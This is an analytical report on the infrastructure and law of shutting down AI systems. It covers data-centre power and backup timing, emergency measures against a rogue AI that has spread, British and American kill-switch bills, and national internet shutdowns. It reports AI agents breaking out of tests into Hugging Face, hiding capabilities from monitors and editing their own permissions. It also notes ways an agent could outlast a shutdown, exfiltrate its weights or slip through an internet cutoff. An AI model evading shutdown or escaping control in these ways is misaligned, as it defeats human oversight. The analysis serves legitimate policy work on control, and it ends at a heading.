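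A growing number of sites barely depend on a utility. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the AI infrastructure firm Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant to supplement the grid at its campus in Abilene, Texas. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) counts 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, that plan to generate power on site. Cutting off the gas might not shut down such a site either. Axios describes an off-grid site in Virginia that ran on diesel when its turbines failed for 24 hours.

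Grid operators rely on data centres being able to switch to backup power. During a winter storm in early 2026, the US energy secretary authorised several grid operators to tell data centres to turn on their backup generators, leaving more electricity for everyone else, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). PJM has since proposed a standing authority to force large users off the grid in emergencies if they haven't brought their own generation, according to Spotlight PA (2026). In both cases the computers are supposed to keep running, so disconnecting a data centre from the grid under such rules does not stop any AI.

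OpenAI has come closer to offering a real reduction by agreeing that Georgia Power may cut the supply to a planned 3,200 MW campus by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). Even the full reduction would leave 2,200 MW, and batteries or on-site generators could replace some of the lost supply. If all 3,200 MW stopped at once, the grid would lose nearly as much load as it did in July 2026, so the data centre's operator should warn the grid operator first, if only by a minute or two.

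### A worked example

Suppose that a system has to be stopped in a single data centre. The figures below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

- **Load:** the site draws a steady 100 MW.
- **Batteries:** they can carry that load for five minutes, which takes about 8.3 megawatt-hours.
- **Generators:** they take over after 30 seconds and do not break down.
- **Fuel:** there is enough for 48 hours at full load, and no deliveries arrive.
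- **Staff:** two trained technicians are on site. They need ten minutes to reach the electrical rooms and get ready, and another ten to open the 20 breakers that feed the racks.

If the utility cuts the supply, batteries power the site for half a minute, then generators power it for 48 hours. The generators also recharge the batteries, which power the site for another five minutes after the generators stop.

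| What happens | Time until the last rack stops |
|---|---|
| The utility cuts the supply | 48 hours and 5 minutes |
| The utility cuts the supply and every generator fails to start | 5 minutes |
| The technicians open only the incoming breaker | About 48 hours |
| The technicians disable the generators, then open the incoming breaker | About 15 minutes |
| The technicians open the breakers that feed the racks | 20 minutes |

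The operator is more than 140 times as fast as the utility. Even with a two-hour drive, the technicians finish in about a twentieth of the utility's time. Letting the batteries run down is slightly quicker here than opening 20 breakers. It gives programs five minutes to save their work, but the agent also gets those five minutes.

The backup fuel could last longer than the utility's figure if somebody inside wants the AI to keep running. By switching off everything except one 20 MW cluster, they could make it last about five times as long, or roughly ten days. With fuel deliveries, they could run the site indefinitely. A generator produces about 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon of diesel, so the full site burns about 170,000 gallons a day, or some 19 large tanker loads. Police could easily spot and turn back that many trucks, so blockading the fuel may be more useful than cutting the power line,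 though it would still take days to work.

Twenty minutes is also enough time to send out a terabyte of model weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so the technicians would do better to close the router ports or unplug the external network cables on their way to the electrical rooms.

### Emergency measures for a system that has spread

An appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a July 2025 paper by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists measures for an emergency shutdown. The first is to find the hardware that a rogue system is running on, for example by tracing its IP address. In the optimistic case, the system has reached only a few data centres that are easy to locate. In the pessimistic case, many copies are running on home computers or on a botnet, a network of machines that hackers control without the owners'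 knowledge, and the researchers think that finding them all might be effectively impossible.

Other proposed measures would make it harder for a system to spread. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work websites could check that their customers are real, identified people, so that an agent can't easily rent a server or earn money. Governments could look for security holes before an AI finds them, and run publicity campaigns asking people not to help rogue systems. Circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains would automatically keep one failure from causing the next, which would limit the damage but not stop the AI.

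The shutdown measures depend on how far the system has spread. The researchers consider a shutdown relatively straightforward in technical terms if the system is confined to data centres. The worked example supports this when the operator helps, but much less when the shutdown can only be done through the utility. The researchers doubt that a system spread across personal computers could be shut down. They suggest research into switching off parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and cyber weapons that could reach a great many machines.

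Switching off a region's grid would stop desktop computers at once and laptops within hours, while the data centres would keep running for days. It might make sense against copies on home computers, but it would be a poor way to stop a system that was also running in a data centre.

The same researchers give preliminary grades for how ready various technologies are. They see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres, monitoring them continuously or installing controls there, such as chip kill switches. They give the lowest grade to tracking chips through secure hardware, which they thought lacked even a working prototype. Nvidia's monitoring software has since provided part of this capability.

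### What has to be ready beforehand

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The worked example assumed considerable preparation, with technicians on duty, the right drawings available, and no doubt about which building to stop.

The operator needs an inventory of workloads that lists, for each rack, the tenant, the contact person, the type of work and what would fail if it stopped. A cloud provider can build most of this from its own records, but a colocation landlord would have to ask the tenants. The inventory goes out of date quickly, and even a company searching its own machines can miss things, as OpenAI did in July. Staff also need a copy they can read when the network is down.

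Shutdown orders also need a secure channel, because a forged order would be an easy way to attack every tenant in a building. An agent that could read the operator's email might also learn of a real order before the technicians did, or delete it. A sensible arrangement would use a phone line or radio that doesn't depend on the site's own network, codes agreed in advance, and a call back to a known number. Each check takes time, perhaps a few minutes, during which the model's weights could be sent off-site. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" in its own systems, which would take people out of the process. That is easier to accept for one company's research jobs, which it can restart the same day, than for a building that holds a hospital's records.

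A shutdown also needs people on site, and at night a data centre may have only a handful of technicians and security guards, who may work for a contractor and have no authority to open breakers. They would need training, keys, protective clothing, and an up-to-date diagram showing which breakers feed the racks and which only start the generators. Practice is probably the largest gap. Most data centres in Loudoun County test their generators by running them for about an hour a week, according to SlashGear, but operators have no comparable commercial reason to rehearse a full shutdown, which would cause an outage. An amendment proposed in Britain would place duties on operators in this area.

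### Starting again

Restoring power in the wrong order can restart the job that the shutdown was meant to stop. Many schedulers automatically put a job back in the queue when its machines fail, including after an emergency power cut. Responders therefore have to clear the queue, or keep the scheduler off, before they turn on any servers. They also have to block access to the dangerous model's checkpoints without deleting them, since investigators will want to study them.

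Technicians restore power in stages. They check the switchgear, set the generators to start automatically again and close the breakers one at a time, since thousands of power supplies switching on together would draw a surge of current. Cooling has to be running before the racks are switched on. During Facebook's 2021 outage, power use at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts, and engineers brought services back gradually because they feared that a sudden rise in load would damage electrical systems or crash the software again. Reconnecting to the grid can also be slow. After the July 2024 event in Virginia, the sites did not return to grid power automatically and stayed on their own power for hours, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026).

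Staff usually restart storage and network equipment first, then the servers, while the site is still cut off from the outside. If an agent had administrator rights, staff can't trust what is on the disks, so they have to reinstall the servers' software from clean copies, check the management controllers for tampering and replace every password and key the agent could have read. Hugging Face did much of this after the July break-in. Unaffected tenants will press to restart sooner, and the operator can let them if the inventory shows that their machines shared nothing with the agent's.

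Operators reconnect the outside links last, once investigators know how the system got out. Haste is most dangerous at this step. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only days after the company had resumed its security tests.

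## What the proposed laws would allow

Technicians who can shut down a data centre in twenty minutes still need someone with the authority to order it, and few operators would pay for training and rehearsals unless the law required them. A British amendment proposed in 2026 would have let a minister order a data centre to shut down and required operators to prepare for such an order. The main American bill applies to the companies that run and sell the largest models, not to data centres.

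### The British clause on data centres

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates rules from 2018 that require essential services, such as power networks and hospitals, to protect their computer systems. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed a new clause, NC12, about "last-resort powers" over data centres and AI. By 3 June 2026, eleven other MPs had signed it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

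UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, to create shutdown powers through regulations, but it would not itself create a switch. A government that disliked the idea could accept the clause and never write the regulations. The only major duty that would apply without regulations is a requirement for the minister to report to Parliament every six months on what causes or might cause AI emergencies.

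The regulations could let the minister order the shutdown of a whole data centre, or only of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre". The narrower order would let other systems, such as a hospital's records, keep running. However, it is usually a data centre's tenants who deploy AI systems, and NC12 puts duties only on the data centre's operator. An operator that rents out space for tenants' own servers can't see what each server is running, so it could obey the narrower order only by cutting power to all of the tenant's racks or by persuading the tenant to act.

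The minister could use either option only in an "AI security or operational emergency". That means having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- **A compromise:** something has gone wrong with the security or operation of a "relevant" computer system, which roughly means one that an essential activity relies on.
- **An AI cause:** an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
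- **A catastrophic risk:** the compromise has a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to Britain's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Suppose an AI agent used by thousands of British people breaks into an electricity company's control system and starts disconnecting substations. All three conditions would hold, even if a criminal gang were directing the agent, so the power is not limited to rogue AI. If a chatbot instead helped somebody make a dangerous pathogen, many people might die, but the minister could not use the power because nobody would have compromised a computer system. This limit probably exists because NC12 was an amendment to a cyber security bill.

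Where a computer system is involved, the threshold is fairly low. The minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe in a reasonable likelihood, and the AI need only have contributed. This lets the minister act before anybody is hurt, as an emergency power must, but an honest minister could be wrong quite often.

Despite the name "last-resort powers", NC12 does not require the minister to try anything else first, to prefer stopping one AI system to closing the building, or to lift the order after a certain time. General principles of public law would still apply, and the regulations could add limits. Government amendments to the Bill in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 4 September, are stricter. They would let a minister direct essential services to stop using a particular supplier's products, but the minister would have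 to consider each direction necessary and proportionate, and would normally have to consult the service and the supplier first.

### What operators would have to do

If a government made the regulations, the regulations would have to place duties on operators of data centres used for training, deploying or running AI. These duties would address several of the practical gaps in a shutdown. Operators would need the technical equipment to obey a shutdown order and a secure channel for receiving one from the minister. They would have to hold regular exercises to test whether they could receive an order safely and carry it out. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before the data centre could resume operations.

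The last of these duties could cause problems in a shared building. If one tenant's AI caused the emergency, the landlord could not fix the model, but the building would have to stay closed until somebody had put preventive measures in place. The other tenants would have to wait for a company they have no contract with. The regulations could solve this by letting unaffected halls reopen early, but NC12 does not require that.

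Breaking any of these duties would be a criminal offence, although NC12 sets no penalty. The regulations could also let the minister, or someone the minister appoints, act directly on a reasonable belief that an operator is committing the offence, has committed it or is about to. That person could close the premises, switch systems off, or take any other action needed to control the risk from an AI emergency. This would partly solve the problem of an unwilling operator, since the minister could send engineers to shut the systems down. The power to close premises is broader, because it depends on a suspected offence and the text does not clearly require an emergency as well. Read literally, the text would let a minister close a data centre because its operator had skipped its shutdown drills.

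### The report to Parliament and the High Court

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to lay a report before Parliament setting out the order and the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The data centre would already be off by then. The order would not need Parliament's approval and would not lapse if Parliament opposed it. By contrast, under the government's own September amendments, some regulations that a minister made urgently would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

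The High Court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements placed on an operator, add new ones or order compensation. But only operators and providers against whom the minister has used the enforcement powers, such as closing the premises, could apply. An operator who obeyed the original order at once would have no special remedy under NC12 and would have to seek ordinary judicial review, in which a court asks whether a public body acted lawfully. Oddly, an operator who refused would have a clearer route to compensation than one who cooperated. NC12 gives no separate right to the tenants, who may lose more than the landlord.

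### Would NC12 cover a model still in training?

The proposed powers probably would not cover a model that is still training and that nobody outside the company can use. NC12 defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services, and such a model is available to neither group. If it broke out and attacked the power grid, the first and third conditions for an emergency might be met, but the second, which requires use or deployment, would not be. Both kinds of shutdown order need an emergency, so the minister could not use even the broader one to close the building where the model was training.

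A system might still count as available if an essential service, such as a hospital trust, were already trying out an early version, since the clause sets no minimum number of essential services. It might also count if the developer had a large British staff who all used the model internally, though a court would have to decide how many people make up "a substantial number of individuals". The enforcement power could also apply to a training site, but only if the operator were suspected of breaching its duties.

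Those duties do cover data centres used for training. The operator of a training site would therefore have to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it, even though the minister could not lawfully order a shutdown because of anything an unreleased model did. Whether or not the drafters intended this omission, it is important because an unreleased prototype took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

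### The version in the House of Lords

MPs finished their first round of work on the Bill on 16 June and sent it to the Lords without NC12. The government easily defeated other proposed additions that day. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that one, for a national strategy on dependence on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77.

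Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, and Baroness Kidron then took up Sobel's idea in an amendment. Sobel's clause was in print by 3 June, and the peers' amendment appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which goes up to 21 August. Press accounts give the later date of September for the amendment, and Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) wrongly puts Sobel's proposal after it. The public argument took place in September. Arab48 reports that at a sitting on 1 September Clement-Jones warned that security agencies and regulators had no flexible legal means of physically or digitally shutting down an advanced autonomous model that was out of control.

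Most of the text is the same as NC12, but the Lords version closes much of the training gap. An emergency could arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", as well as from one deployed on a substantial scale. This would include a model that escaped during training, because it would be operating from a data centre even if the public had never used it. The minister could then close the data centre, but could not stop the unreleased model alone, because that option still applies only to systems deployed on a substantial scale. This limit is presumably unintended, and a few words would fix it.

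The Lords version also creates duties for "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. Providers would need their own shutdown equipment, secure channel and exercises. The minister could then send the order to the company that can stop the model, so the data centre operator would not have to guess what to shut down. Operators and providers who broke their duties could face up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

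Some cross-references became incorrect when the drafters added the penalties. The duty to tell an operator about its right to go to the High Court now refers to the subsection on penalties instead of the one on closing premises. Such slips are common in amendments meant to start a discussion, and government lawyers would normally redraft any amendment that ministers accepted.

Kidron also proposed a new clause on "red lines", which would require AI products classed as digital services under the Bill to get approval from the government's AI Security Institute before release in Britain. Their makers would have to show that the products could not do certain things, including evade shutdown or copy themselves in ways that threaten data. Proving that a model cannot do something is much harder than showing that it did not do it in a test. It is also unclear whether chatbots count as digital services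 under the Bill, and Kidron tabled a further amendment to find out.

### Why the government refused

Peers examined the Bill in September in Grand Committee, which does not hold votes, so an amendment that the government opposes cannot pass at that stage. The government rejected the call for a kill switch on Friday 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to models in the UK would not prevent people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. The Cabinet Office added that companies are responsible for making their products safe, that the AI Security Institute is studying emerging risks, and that the Bill will improve the cyber security of data centres and other services. Officials said the government was considering whether it needed more targeted measures,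 which would have to be proportionate.

The point about other countries has some force, and it applies to any national switch, but it addresses a slightly different proposal. Blocking access to a model in Britain means stopping British users from reaching it, wherever it runs, while both versions of the clause are mainly about machines inside Britain. If a dangerous system were running in a data centre near London, closing the centre would stop that copy, even if others kept running in Virginia. The government did not explain what it would do in that case. Clement-Jones argues that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", and the statement did not cite such a power.

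The government's amendments on suppliers would let a minister direct, say, an electricity company to stop using an AI service that posed a risk to national security, even if the supplier was abroad. That would cut the service off from one important customer but leave it running for everyone else. Each direction would have to give the recipient a reasonable period to comply, so the power is better suited to dealing with a supplier that ministers have come to distrust than to stopping an attack under way.

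Others thought the amendment was incomplete. According to Arab48, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that having kill switches was better than not having them, but that British politicians should concentrate on persuading the United States to adopt rules that would slow AI development. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported an industry view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A country could follow both suggestions and still adopt the clause.

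### Sobel's superintelligence bill

In September Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of "artificial superintelligence". According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, get round or displace the human authorities responsible. The government could also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into building such a system, and would have to work towards an international ban.

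Sobel's bill would cover a model in training, because it bans development and does not wait for an emergency. But it requires a much harder judgement than NC12, under which a minister must judge whether an AI system has helped to compromise a computer network. Under Sobel's bill, somebody must judge what a system could do to the authorities if it tried. By the time the evidence was conclusive, the authorities might no longer be able to enforce the ban. This is probably why the bill also restricts precursors, since it is easier to count chips than to measure what a model could do to a government.

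NC12 uses the term "superintelligence" once, as an example of AI systems that can escape human oversight and upset international stability. The term appears in a list of topics that the minister's six-monthly reports must cover, and no power or duty to shut anything down depends on it. ControlAI therefore overstated what NC12 does in describing it as possibly the first law to define superintelligence.

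Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported on 15 September that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the superintelligence bill, and that the government had replied that it was not the right approach. It is a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law without government help. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, its second reading, the first debate on its principles, is set for 13 November, and it is unlikely to get much further. Its American counterpart, the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also halt AI development more generally until the United States had safety rules. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links both bills to growing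 fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

### Where the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill stands

The Bill itself has government support and was close to the end of its passage by late 2026. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry.

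Commentators disagree about how strong this clause is. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world they are based. Jack Miller of the security firm HelmGuard considers it too weak. He explains in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, so it does not cover an agent that misbehaves without causing an incident. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one. Smith and Miller could both be right, since a power can cover companies anywhere in the world and still apply only after something has gone wrong. Under either reading, the clause would not let anyone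 switch anything off.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, had already noticed the same gap in the government's broader promises. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she said AI minister Kanishka Narayan's October pledges included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

The Bill went back to the Commons with the Lords' changes, and MPs debated it in November. It is not known to have become law by early December or to contain a shutdown power.

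The Bill would regulate data centres even without a kill switch. At the committee stage in February, the government proposed that Ofcom, the communications regulator, should oversee them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), medium and large third-party data centres and very large enterprise data centres would have to manage their risks and report incidents. Third-party data centres rent space or computing to others, while a company runs an enterprise data centre for itself. The threshold is a rated IT load (the power a site's computers are designed to draw) of 1 MW for third-party sites and 10 MW for enterprise sites.

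These thresholds would cover any site that could train one of the largest models, but would exempt some sites that could run many copies of one. A server with eight recent AI chips draws about 14 kilowatts, so a 10 MW enterprise site holds about 5,600 chips, well short of the tens of thousands that a large training run can require. A third-party site just under 1 MW could hold about 70 such servers, each running a full copy of a model with a trillion weights. An AI developer that used its own building only for its own models would probably count as an enterprise, so it could run about 700 copies without passing the 10 MW threshold.

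Kidron proposed letting Ofcom regulate a smaller site if an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life. Ofcom would consider the site's customers and its connections with essential services. The power could cover a small site that many hospitals depend on, but not necessarily one full of AI chips, whose importance in an emergency has little to do with who its customers are.

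NC12 and the Lords version use the Bill's definition of a data centre but set no minimum size. The regulations would therefore determine whether the shutdown power applied only to data centres above the Bill's size thresholds. If it did, smaller sites would have no duty to prepare for a shutdown order, and the minister might have no power to send them one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the main American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it was not a response to that disclosure. The bill would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps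 to protect American networks.

The bill would cover only the largest AI systems and companies. A system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for about three and a half months. A company counts if it operates such a system or a product built on one, offers the system to others through an online service, and earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

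The duties fall on companies that operate a system and sell access to it, so the bill could bind a cloud provider or another deployer as well as the developer, although the press has described it as a rule for developers. The $500 million must also come from the AI system. A company that earned billions from advertising and $50 million from its AI would not be covered, and neither would a start-up in the year it released an extremely capable first model. A developer that only published its weights for others to download would probably escape too, because it would not be offering a service. CISA's director would have to update the definitions every year, taking account of national security, costs to small businesses and how companies release their weights. Without these updates, increasingly capable models would fall below the $100 million line, because training a model of a given ability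 gets cheaper over time.

Within 90 days of the law's passing, CISA would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not define "shut down", and it does not mention data centres, power, network links or stopping a training run. A landlord who only houses a covered company's servers would have no duties, so if the company could not or would not stop its model, the government could not order anyone else to do so under this bill.

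CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated system, in which the response depends on how severe and how immediate the risk is. The possible measures include:

- slowing the model's output, or limiting its users or its computing power;
- disabling one of its capabilities, such as the ability to run code;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

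The last measure has no equivalent in the British clauses, and it could prevent a good deal of collateral harm. A hospital that had built its booking system on a model could continue with last year's version while the current one was off. When writing the rules, CISA would have to consider these measures and whether each might disrupt critical infrastructure, but it could decide not to require them.

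### When the government could give an order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
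- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Two of these are very broad because they require no harm. The bill's examples of loss of control are a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, and one that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting. Coding agents sometimes edit files that control their own permissions, usually just to finish a task. Suppose a company's agents carried out 50 million tasks a day and did this in one of every million. The company would have 50 reportable incidents a day, each of which would in principle give the Secretary grounds for an order. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent the worst overreactions, but important reports could get lost among the rest.

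The power is narrower than the British one in that the incident must already have occurred, whereas under NC12 a minister could act on the risk alone. Evidence of an imminent disaster would not be enough for an order unless the system had already done something on the list. If an AI deceives its monitors before it attacks, the deception may count as an incident of the broad third kind and allow an order before the attack, provided somebody notices it. If a person uses a model to attack a power station, the bill would apply mainly through the second kind of incident, after the deaths or the damage.

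The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws, and the bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment. The exclusion is sensible in principle, because testers try to make models misbehave, and companies would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident.

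OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's three incidents also happened during tests. Whether the bill would have covered them depends on how a court read the word "outside". If it means outside the testing activity, the agents were inside a test the whole time and the Secretary would have had no power. If it means outside the test environment, they left the test when they reached the internet, and the attack on real servers was a covered incident. The definition of red-teaming supports the second reading, because an environment the agents have escaped is hardly controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing an order would argue for the first reading. Adding a sentence on tests that affect outsiders would resolve the ambiguity.

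The exclusion does not extend to ordinary training. If a covered company's unreleased model tried to copy its weights during a training run, that would probably be a covered incident, but NC12 would not apply to it. This is somewhat uncertain because the bill describes covered companies by the systems they offer to others, and a company might argue that its unreleased models fall outside the scheme.

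### Orders, appeals and fines

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable. It would have to preserve the model's weights and logs, which investigators need, and tell users, as far as it could, how the order would affect them. It would then confirm to the government that it had complied, and CISA would check by inspecting the site, auditing the company or examining its data. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident and the order, but would have no deadline.

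| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Secretary decides | 5 days after the request; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order | 60 days after the order |

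A company that used the full 48 hours could wait a week for an answer with its model switched off. That is shorter than the nineteen days that two of Anthropic's models were unavailable in June, but it is a long time for a business whose product is the model. The 15 days allowed for reporting are a bigger problem for stopping an attack. The agents in the July break-in finished on Hugging Face's servers in about three days, so a company could report well within the deadline but long after an order would have been useful.

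Companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the maximum fine for disobeying an order could ruin it within weeks. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from one model would lose more by switching it off than by paying that fine. The fine alone might not be enough to make the largest developers comply, though the government could also go to court to enforce the order, and few companies would want to defend keeping a dangerous model running. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them.

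### Other American proposals

Two other federal proposals are the AI Emergency Button Act and the FRONTIER Act, which includes a suspension power. Neither is known to have become law by December 2026.

California has come closer than Congress to a working rule. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have a "full shutdown" capability before training a model that cost more than $100 million in computing. Unlike Lieu's bill, it expressly covered stopping the training. It would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. Newsom objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He ordered a study of kill switches on 18 September 2026,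 but the study does not give anyone the power to use one.

| Proposal | Who has duties | What the government could stop | What triggers the power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC12, Britain | Data-centre operators | A data centre, or AI systems in it | A compromise of essential computer systems, to which an AI in wide use contributed, and a catastrophic risk | MPs sent the Bill to the Lords without it |
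| Clement-Jones amendment, Britain | Data-centre operators and AI providers | A data centre, or an AI system in wide use | The same, but any AI operating from a data centre counts | The government refused it; not known to be in the Bill |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, Britain | Anyone developing, deploying or running such a system | Its development and use, and access to precursors | What the system could do, before any incident | No government support |
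| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | Companies that run and sell the largest models | A model, or some users' access to it; no buildings | A covered incident that has occurred outside structured testing | Introduced; not known to have become law |
| Newsom's order, California | No company, as far as kill switches are concerned | Nothing | None | Experts asked to study kill switches |

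## What shutting down the internet involves

None of these bills would let a government disconnect the public internet, although older laws in both countries come closer. Some governments elsewhere cut off or restrict it many times a year. To do this they have to act on a lot of equipment, because the internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks, with no central machine. Phone companies, cloud providers, universities and others own these networks and agree to carry one another's traffic.

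### How a government disconnects a country

Most shutdowns start with a government order to internet providers. The order names an area, a type of service and sometimes an end date, and the providers' engineers carry it out. A mobile operator can switch off data in one province and leave phone calls working. Providers rarely refuse, since the government also grants their licences.

Engineers can cut off a whole country by withdrawing its routes. Each network uses the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. If a network withdraws its announcement, routers around the world delete the route within minutes and can no longer deliver traffic to those addresses. In the early hours of 28 January 2011, Egypt's main providers withdrew about 3,500 routes, most of them within half an hour, and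 most of the country stayed offline for five days. After a withdrawal, two customers of the same provider may still be able to reach each other, as long as neither depends on a server abroad.

In 2026 Iran used filtering, a more selective method in which equipment at the country's borders discards all traffic except that of users and services on an approved list. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Obustava interneta dodatno otežava život Irancima usred rata* reports that cross-border traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier average for nearly all of the first 52 days. Favoured institutions, companies and individuals kept their connections, and business owners and academics could later buy access through a scheme called Internet Pro.

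An AI agent could get around the shutdown by breaking into just one exempt organisation. Some automated traffic appears to have got through in Iran. *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bitcoin activity fell to about 20% of its normal level near the start of the shutdown and had recovered to more than 75% by the end. This is only weak evidence of a leak, because the transaction data do not show who was connected or how.

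Providers can also block the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as a website's into the numeric addresses that computers use. Most customers rely on their provider's DNS servers, and the provider can make those servers return no answer or a false one. This is an easy way to block a single website, but it would hardly hinder an AI agent, because a program with a list of numeric addresses doesn't need to look anything up.

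The most physical method is to close internet exchanges, the buildings where many networks connect to one another, and the stations where undersea cables come ashore. Technicians unplug the equipment or cut its power, which can't be reversed remotely with software. Satellite connections bypass these buildings, but governments have begun to target them too. Access Now's *Rising and resisting in the darkness* (2026) counts 14 shutdowns of low-orbit satellite services in seven countries in 2025, up from four shutdowns in 2024.

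### Why the number of gateways matters

A country is easy to disconnect if all its international traffic passes through one or two companies, particularly if the state owns them. Iran's international traffic goes through a state-controlled company, so the government needs the cooperation of very few people.

Suppose that each company with a foreign connection independently has a 95% chance of cutting it correctly within an hour. With two companies, the chance of a complete cut is about 90%. With 40 companies it is about 13%, and with 200 it is almost zero. The United States has cables on several coasts, land links to Canada and Mexico, and cloud companies with private fibre networks. It also hosts a large share of the world's websites and AI models, so even a perfect cut at the border would leave Americans, and any AI system in an American data centre, with most of the internet they use.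 The government would also have to break the connections between domestic networks.

A densely connected country can still black out a province or a city, as India often does, because providers only have to stop serving customers in that area. Such orders mainly affect ordinary subscribers. They might cut off a phone or home computer running an agent, but cutting off a data centre with several carriers and private lines would require a separate order, which amounts to isolating a single site.

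### Shutting down the whole internet to stop a rogue AI

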